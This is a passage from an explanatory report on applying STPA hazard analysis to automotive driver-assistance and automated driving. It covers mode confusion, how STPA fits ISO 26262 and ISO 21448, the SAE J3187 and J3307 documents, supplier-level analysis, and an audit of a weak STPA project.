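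2 / 100,000 = 20 per million

10 / 10,000,000 = 1 per million

The count also depends on how finely the analysts divide commands and contexts. They could turn one UCA into two by treating a parked car and a pedestrian as separate kinds of obstacle. The study has no count for fully manual parking, so it cannot show whether automation makes parking safer.

Thomas presented the overlaps as a chance to reuse analysis. A team that had already analysed 2b could carry over 60 of the 72 unsafe control actions at level 3 and concentrate on the 12 new ones, but would still need to check whether the 60 old ones had new causes.

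### A highway feature at three levels of detail

A confused driver has less time to react at highway speed than when parking, where the car moves slowly and the driver can usually stop it. In spring 2016 two students, Diogo Castilho and France, analysed Tesla's Autopilot in a project that Thomas later presented. The unsafe control actions they identified included an unsafe steering override by the driver while Autopilot was on and inadequate braking by the software for an obstacle ahead.

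Cabosky (2020) made a longer study of a highway feature in *Application of hierarchy to STPA*, a master's thesis that Thomas advised. The feature, highway traffic assist, was a level 2 system proposed by Zenuity, a developer of driver-assistance software. Cabosky analysed it three times using the Engineering for Humans extension, adding detail each time and concentrating on the interface between the driver and the feature. The aim was to find out what kinds of recommendations an analyst could make at each level of detail.

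An illustrative version shows how this might work:

1. **The driver, the feature and the car.** The driver does not steer when the feature is not steering. The feature must therefore tell the driver whenever it stops.
2. **The feature's modes.** The feature drops into standby when its camera loses the lane markings. It must therefore warn the driver before it stops steering, while there is still time to take over.
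3. **The display and sensors.** The symbols for "on" and "standby" differ only in colour, and the driver cannot tell them apart in bright sun. They must therefore have different shapes, and a sound should mark the change.

Cabosky found that each level produced significant insights into the design, which supports starting the analysis early. She also evaluated how much certain errors in the control structure affected the results. Such errors matter especially in the driver's part of the diagram. For example, an analyst who forgets that turning the wheel overrides the feature won't consider when an override could be unsafe.

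The thesis demonstrates the analysis on one proposed feature. It shows that an analyst can work through successive levels of detail, but not that doing so finds more than starting with a detailed design would.

### Testing what the driver believes

An analyst can suggest that a driver might misread a display, but finding out whether drivers do requires a test. In *A System-based Safety Assurance Framework for Human-Vehicle Interactions*, researchers at the University of Warwick turned the three kinds of belief into test scenarios. They worked on a level 4 prototype with a safety driver, a person who sits in a self-driving test car and takes over when necessary.

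In the researchers' example, the safety driver brakes too late for a roundabout while the automated system is off. The driver might believe the system is on, that it will slow the car, and that the roundabout is still far away. One reason could be that the driver relies on a status display that is slow to update. The testers therefore delay the display as the car approaches the roundabout to see whether the driver forms these false beliefs. The researchers call the delay a "stimulating point".

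The driver passes the test if neither the false beliefs nor the reasons for them arise. The researchers assume that a driver without those beliefs would not brake late. The parking example shows that this test is too lenient, because a driver can have correct beliefs and still wait to brake. A stricter test would also require the driver to brake in time. Still, the approach lets engineers find out which of their scenarios happen with real people, and with enough drivers they could estimate how often.

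### Who can do the analysis

An engineer can fill in all the boxes of the model and learn very little. For example, the engineer might explain a missed mode change as "driver was distracted", recommend a warning sound and look no further. A specialist in human factors, the study of how people's abilities and limits should shape design, would ask how many other sounds the car already makes and whether drivers have learned to ignore them.

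Harrington takes this objection seriously in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of Sociotechnical Systems* (2025), an MIT master's thesis supervised by Leveson. Harrington writes that research has not supported engineers' frequent belief that they can spot design flaws that affect people because they are people themselves. Most engineers have little training in human factors, and only 15 US universities have an undergraduate programme in it registered with the field's professional society. Without that expertise, analysts who use STPA may miss important scenarios.

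Thomas had kept the model simple partly for the engineers' sake. In his 2018 talk he compared drivers who struggle to understand complex automation with engineers who struggle to understand complex models of human behaviour. A more realistic model of the mind does not help a design team that cannot apply it. France presented the method as a framework for dialogue between human-factors experts and other engineers, which implies that the experts should take part. The objection is strongest when a company uses the method instead of hiring such experts.

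Later work at MIT has added more guidance. Bishop, Harrington and colleagues tailored STPA to mode confusion in *System theoretic process analysis for identification of sources of mode confusion* (2023). Harrington's thesis goes further by providing detailed templates that prompt an analyst to consider causes drawn from human-factors research. It extends France's work from the person operating the system to the managers and organisations above them. For a car, that could mean asking why a manager approved a confusing display as well as why a driver misread it.

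Templates should help an engineer who doesn't know what to ask, though someone can fill in a template as superficially as a box in a diagram. Harrington demonstrated them on over-the-counter medical tests in the United States. The people involved in those tests usually have much longer to think than a driver whose car has just stopped steering.

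## Using STPA under ISO and SAE standards, and judging the result

After finishing an STPA of a parking or highway feature, an engineer still has to fit the results into the carmaker's safety process. Two ISO standards govern much of that process. ISO 26262 covers systems that malfunction, while ISO 21448 covers systems that work as built but cannot cope with a situation, or that people misuse in foreseeable ways. A single STPA produces results for both, so someone has to sort them and translate them into each standard's terms.

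### ISO 26262 and the rating that STPA lacks

ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety*, addresses hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems, including interactions between them, but not the systems' nominal performance. It applies to an AEB computer that brakes because of a memory fault, but not to a working camera that cannot detect a pedestrian against low sun.

Early in the process, engineers define the "item", which is the vehicle function they are analysing, and carry out a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA). They rate each hazardous situation for the severity of the injuries (S1 to S3), for exposure, meaning how often the car is in such a situation (E1 to E4), and for controllability, meaning how hard it is for the driver or others to avoid the harm (C1 to C3). The ratings determine the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which runs from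 A to D. Level D demands the most rigorous development and testing. The standard sets out the combinations in a table, but adding the class numbers gives the same answer:

S + E + C = 10 → ASIL D

S + E + C = 9 → ASIL C

S + E + C = 8 → ASIL B

S + E + C = 7 → ASIL A

A lower sum requires only ordinary quality management. Suppose a fault makes AEB brake hard on a clear motorway with another car close behind. A team might rate this S2, E4 and C3, which adds up to 9, or ASIL C. The same fault at parking speed might get S1, E4 and C2, which adds up to 7, or ASIL A. A safety goal that covers both situations takes the higher level.

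STPA would list both situations as unsafe control actions, but it has no step for rating their severity or probability. Engineers therefore still need the HARA to assign the ASIL.

ISO 26262 does not restrict companies to particular methods of hazard analysis, so they can add STPA. *Integrating STPA into ISO 26262 Process for Requirement Development* (Suo, Yako and colleagues, 2017) showed where it could fit into the standard's process. Suo, who had built the requirements tool at MIT, and engineers from Ford used SysML, a standard language for modelling systems, to connect the STPA results to the functional safety process. The HARA supplies the ASILs, and STPA helps the team evaluate the safety goals and make the design decisions behind the functional safety requirements.

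For the AEB fault, the work might run like this:

1. The HARA assigns ASIL C, and the team sets the safety goal that AEB must not brake hard when the road ahead is clear.
2. Step 3 of STPA gives the unsafe brake command and its context.
3. Step 4 finds a possible cause: the radar freezes and keeps sending its last reading, which showed an obstacle.
4. The team requires the computer to reject old radar readings, and this requirement inherits ASIL C.

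Suo and colleagues added that carmakers, whose processes differ, would need software to apply the map. Work on such support continues. In April 2026 Ford's Kyle Post, who co-wrote the paper, filed *Revise STPA example documentation* (2026), a request to correct and extend the STPA examples for a risk-modelling language.

Engineers disagree about where some STPA results belong in the ISO 26262 process. In *On STPA for Distributed Development of Safe Autonomous Driving*, Nouri, Berger and Törner (2023) note that a study for NHTSA treated unsafe control actions as part of identifying hazards. They argue that this is right only for commands defined for the whole item, and that commands between components inside the car belong to a later stage, when engineers write functional or technical safety requirements. "System" in STPA usually means what ISO 26262 calls the item, which adds to the confusion.

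In *Research on functional safety design for passenger vehicles based on STPA* (2026), Zhong, Fang and colleagues at the Chinese carmaker BYD go further by rating unsafe control actions for severity, exposure and controllability within STPA, then using the ratings to narrow the search for causes. This saves work, but controllability can depend on the cause. A driver can easily brake when a parking feature stops responding, unless a confusing display makes the driver think the feature is still in control. A team that had already given the situation a low rating might never examine the display.

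Other teams keep the older methods and add STPA to them. US government studies of vehicle systems used it alongside methods that start from failures, and *A Model Based Framework for Safety Risk Assessment* (Nag, Ali and Roy Choudhury, 2026) combines the two approaches to justify ASILs. This makes sense for ISO 26262, which is largely about faults.

The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 is still in force, but a new one is being drafted. On 14 October 2026, ISO opened 12-week ballots on the drafts of Part 8, which covers supporting processes, and Part 10, the guidelines. The HARA is in Part 3, now titled "Concept phase". The draft of that part is titled "Product development at the item level", according to *Road vehicles*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, so companies may have to update their process maps.

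### ISO 21448 and the snow-covered kerb

The 2022 standard ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (SOTIF), applies to emergency intervention systems and to driving automation at SAE levels 1 to 5. It includes foreseeable misuse and remote operation, but excludes cybersecurity threats, deliberate abuse of a feature, and the faults that ISO 26262 covers.

The standard's central idea is the functional insufficiency, which is either a gap in the specification or a limit on what the equipment can do. An insufficiency may do no harm for years, until a triggering condition in the surroundings exposes it. In *Tailoring STPA for SOTIF*, a paper led from the German Aerospace Center, Ahlbrecht, Salem and colleagues use the example of an accident involving an automated shuttle approaching a bus stop in snow. They match each part of the accident to a term from the standard and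 a term from STPA.

| Part of the accident | ISO 21448 | STPA |
|---|---|---|
| The designers made no provision for hidden kerbs | Functional insufficiency | Causal factor |
| Snow covers the kerb | Triggering condition | Causal factor |
| The shuttle leaves its lane and drives over the kerb | Hazardous behaviour | Unsafe control action |
| The shuttle is too close to a pedestrian | Hazard | Hazard |
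| Someone is waiting at the bus stop | Scenario condition | Context |
| The collision injures that person | Harm | Loss |

STPA suits this kind of problem because it looks for causes that involve no failure. The standard suggests it as one of several methods for finding triggering conditions and includes a worked example in an annex. Thomas also co-wrote a 2021 paper on using STPA to create test scenarios for automated driving, which Ahlbrecht and colleagues cite as support for SOTIF work.

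STPA's terms do not exactly match those of ISO 21448. STPA's losses can include property damage or lost customer satisfaction, while harm in the standard means physical injury, so a team has to set some of its STPA results aside. STPA also puts conditions such as snow under the same heading as design gaps, although the standard asks for them separately.

"Hazardous behaviour" is the hardest term to match, because ISO 21448 uses it often but does not define it. The standard's annex treats it as equivalent to an unsafe control action. Graubohm, Loba and colleagues (2023) disagree in *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse*. They define hazardous behaviour as a movement of the vehicle, whereas an unsafe control action is usually an error in a command from one controller to another part of the system. For example, if the main computer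 fails to command braking, a separate emergency system may still stop the car, so the unsafe control action does not lead to a hazardous movement. Ahlbrecht and colleagues accept the two terms as synonyms only when the analyst defines the unsafe control action for the whole vehicle.

Graubohm and colleagues at the Technical University of Braunschweig tested the method on a level 4 vehicle in a joint project with Volkswagen. They analysed one hazard, coming too close to pedestrians, and two movements that could cause it: not stopping for someone in the lane, and leaving the lane towards someone nearby. From these, they identified 14 unsafe control actions. They put aside two that involved errors by a remote operator and derived 103 loss scenarios from the other 12.

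Only 55 of the 103 scenarios could involve a triggering condition. Most of the rest concerned faults in control units or communication networks, which ISO 26262 covers. The team then added a fifth step to STPA, in which they identified the triggering conditions for each of the 55 scenarios and the insufficiency that linked each condition to the scenario. They limited themselves to 18 conditions, such as low sun and a dirty road. Some conditions applied to more than 40 scenarios, and some scenarios had up to 14 possible conditions.

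The fifth step makes the results usable under ISO 21448, and the 48 discarded scenarios suggest that one analysis could serve both standards. Graubohm and colleagues propose investigating that connection. They also defend STPA against the complaint that it amounts to random brainstorming, because its search for causes starts from specific unsafe commands. But they criticize it for giving the team little help in finding the hazards that must be listed at the start. If the team overlooks a dangerous movement, it will also miss every scenario that depends on that movement.

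Ahlbrecht and colleagues address this weakness by adding two stages before the search for causes. They first draw a graph of what the vehicle should do and under which conditions. At the bus stop, the shuttle should keep its lane and stop if a passenger is waiting. They then apply keywords such as "not provided" and "too early" to each part of the graph. Changing the manoeuvre produces a case in which the shuttle leaves its lane, while changing the condition "valid bus stop" produces one in which it stops where there is no valid stop and surprises the driver behind. After these two stages, they use STPA to look for causes. They require each loss scenario to include at least one triggering condition and one insufficiency, instead of adding a fifth step.

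The second of those hazards shows why the extra stages are useful, since an analyst concentrating on the waiting passenger could easily forget the traffic behind. The extra stages also require more modelling. Ahlbrecht and colleagues tried the approach on one simplified bus stop, did not analyse misuse in the example, and concede that nobody can guarantee a complete list of behaviours for open traffic.

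ISO is revising this standard too, and began a study of a working draft on 3 July 2026. The revision gives the committee a chance to define "hazardous behaviour". The 2022 edition still applies for now.

### A supplier that cannot see the whole car

STPA works best when the team can see the whole control structure, but a carmaker often buys its cameras, radars and software from companies that know little about the rest of the vehicle. Nouri and colleagues, two of whom work at Volvo Cars, interviewed 14 safety experts from the car industry about this problem in early 2023. The experts averaged 12 years of safety experience.

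Twelve of the 14 said that carmakers and suppliers do not give each other full technical information. Twelve also said that a subsystem supplier does not receive the definition of the complete vehicle function, and eight said that suppliers usually lack the full list of driving scenarios. Without this information, a supplier cannot identify the vehicle's hazards in step 1 or draw the rest of the car in step 2. If it guessed wrong about another company's sensor, its results would be wrong too. The first edition of SAE's guide to STPA, J3187, recommended older methods such as fault tree analysis for detailed subsystems, which leaves the supplier's analysis disconnected from the carmaker's.

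Nouri and colleagues propose a variant called Sub-STPA. The carmaker analyses the whole function and passes the resulting safety requirements to the supplier. The supplier uses those requirements in place of losses and hazards, draws only its own subsystem, and carries out steps 3 and 4 as usual. In their example of a camera system that detects objects, the supplier's diagram shrinks from eight elements to two. Each of the supplier's results traces back to a requirement from the carmaker, and through it to a hazard.

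The researchers showed the experts both versions without saying which was the original, and 11 of the 14 recommended Sub-STPA for such a supplier. This is good evidence that the variant fits how the industry works. It doesn't show how many hazards the variant finds, because the experts judged a hypothetical example and nobody compared the results of two analyses.

Drawing so little of the car also carries a risk. Suppose the camera supplier meets a requirement to report pedestrians within 200 milliseconds, but another company designed the braking software to receive those reports within 100. Neither supplier can find the mismatch alone. Sub-STPA makes the carmaker responsible for finding it, so a weak analysis by the carmaker would leave every supplier working from the wrong requirements. A single supplier would have just as much trouble seeing the feature conflicts that Placke studied.

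### What SAE asks for, and Thomas's part in it

Neither ISO standard explains in detail how to carry out an STPA. SAE International, the engineering body that defines the levels of driving automation, has published two documents that do. Mark Vernacchia, a former General Motors engineer who worked on the parking study, chaired the task force that wrote them. Thomas had a smaller role. His MIT profile lists him as a committee member for ISO 26262 and SAE J3187A.

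The task force began J3187 in 2018 and meant it to be a standard. According to Vernacchia (2025), in *Learnings from Creation of SAE J3307*, its members did not know at first how SAE distinguishes a standard from a recommended practice, and they published the material as a recommended practice. The first edition, SAE International's *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Recommended Practices* (2022), came out in February 2022 and covered automotive systems. In May 2023 the task force widened it to every industry in SAE International's *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Recommended Practices for Evaluations of Safety-Critical Systems* (2023). That September SAE International published two appendices on the same day, one on human-machine interaction and one on SOTIF. By 2025 there were five appendices, with more in preparation on security and medical devices.

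SAE International followed with J3307, *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Standard for All Industries*, in March 2025. *The First Cross-Industry STPA Standard* (Vernacchia, 2025) explains that J3307 sets out what an STPA must contain, while J3187 describes how to do it. For each part of the four steps, J3307 gives the objectives, the activities and the results that the team must document. It also covers the work plan and the people involved, including the facilitator who guides the team. One appendix deals with estimating risk, which the four steps leave out.

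A company can therefore write "STPA according to J3307" into a supplier's contract and check whether the supplier's analysis complies. The standard also includes an instruction to keep up with improvements to the method, and Vernacchia gives Thomas's 2024 procedure for building scenarios as an example. SAE's catalogue listed no newer edition of J3187 in May 2026 or of J3307 in June 2026.

### An audit with 57 zeros

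A team could document every step of J3307 and still miss a hazard, for example by forgetting that a car may be towing a trailer. But if a team skips most of the steps, we can learn little about STPA from its results. Thomas and William Young presented such a case in *Quality Control for Real-World STPA* in March 2026. Young, a former US Air Force officer, created a version of STPA for security.

They described an audit of a government-funded project that had spent several years applying STPA to a non-vehicle information system whose failure would have serious consequences. The engineers were talented and highly educated, but the results had disappointed the sponsor, who had to decide whether to continue, change course or pause. The auditors examined the project's diagrams, hazards and scenarios, interviewed the people involved, and scored the work against 70 items drawn from J3307.

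| Score | Meaning | Items |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not addressed | 57 |
| 1 | Partially addressed | 10 |
| 2 | Mostly addressed | 1 |
| 3 | Fully addressed | 0 |
| – | Not applicable | 2 |

The project earned 12 of a possible 204 points, or about 6%, on the 68 items that applied. The team had used STPA's terms without carrying out most of the activities. Thomas and Young named three main causes: the project had no experienced facilitator, no formal STPA training for its members, and no implementation plan to set out reviews and quality checks.

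The score is harsh in one respect, because J3307 appeared only in March 2025 and the team could not have followed it for much of the project. Some of the zeros may be for documents that nobody had asked for at the time. Without the scores for individual items, it is hard to tell missing paperwork from missing analysis. Still, a team that had followed the 2018 *Handbook* should have scored much higher than 6%.

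Thomas and Young said the standard helped to explain a lack of progress that people might otherwise have attributed to "STPA doesn't work". They may well be right in this case, but if supporters blame the team for every failure, no result can count against the method. The auditors also had a stake in the answer, because both had helped to develop STPA or a version of it, and their advice included training, facilitators and certification.

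J3307 can reduce this problem because it sets the criteria for a proper STPA before anyone knows the outcome. An auditor could score successful and unsuccessful projects without knowing which were which. If the successful ones also scored close to 6%, the missing steps would be a poor explanation for the failure. For comparison, Thomas and Young cited a successful US Air Force project that took one to two weeks to analyse an AI-flown aircraft before its flight tests, but they gave no J3307 score for it.

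Aviation regulators have tested STPA more directly. A report sponsored by the FAA, the US aviation regulator, summarises a joint effort by several authorities to learn and evaluate STPA. *Regulator Evaluations of STPA in Aviation* (2025) describes the procedure. The regulators' specialists chose the questions they wanted to answer, trained in STPA and applied it to real systems that had already passed the standard approval process. A separate team collected data on what had happened to those systems in operation, and the specialists compared these events with the results of both STPA and the standard process. A carmaker could do the same with a parking feature already on sale. A trained team would analyse the original design, and the carmaker would then count how many driver-reported incidents the analysis had missed.
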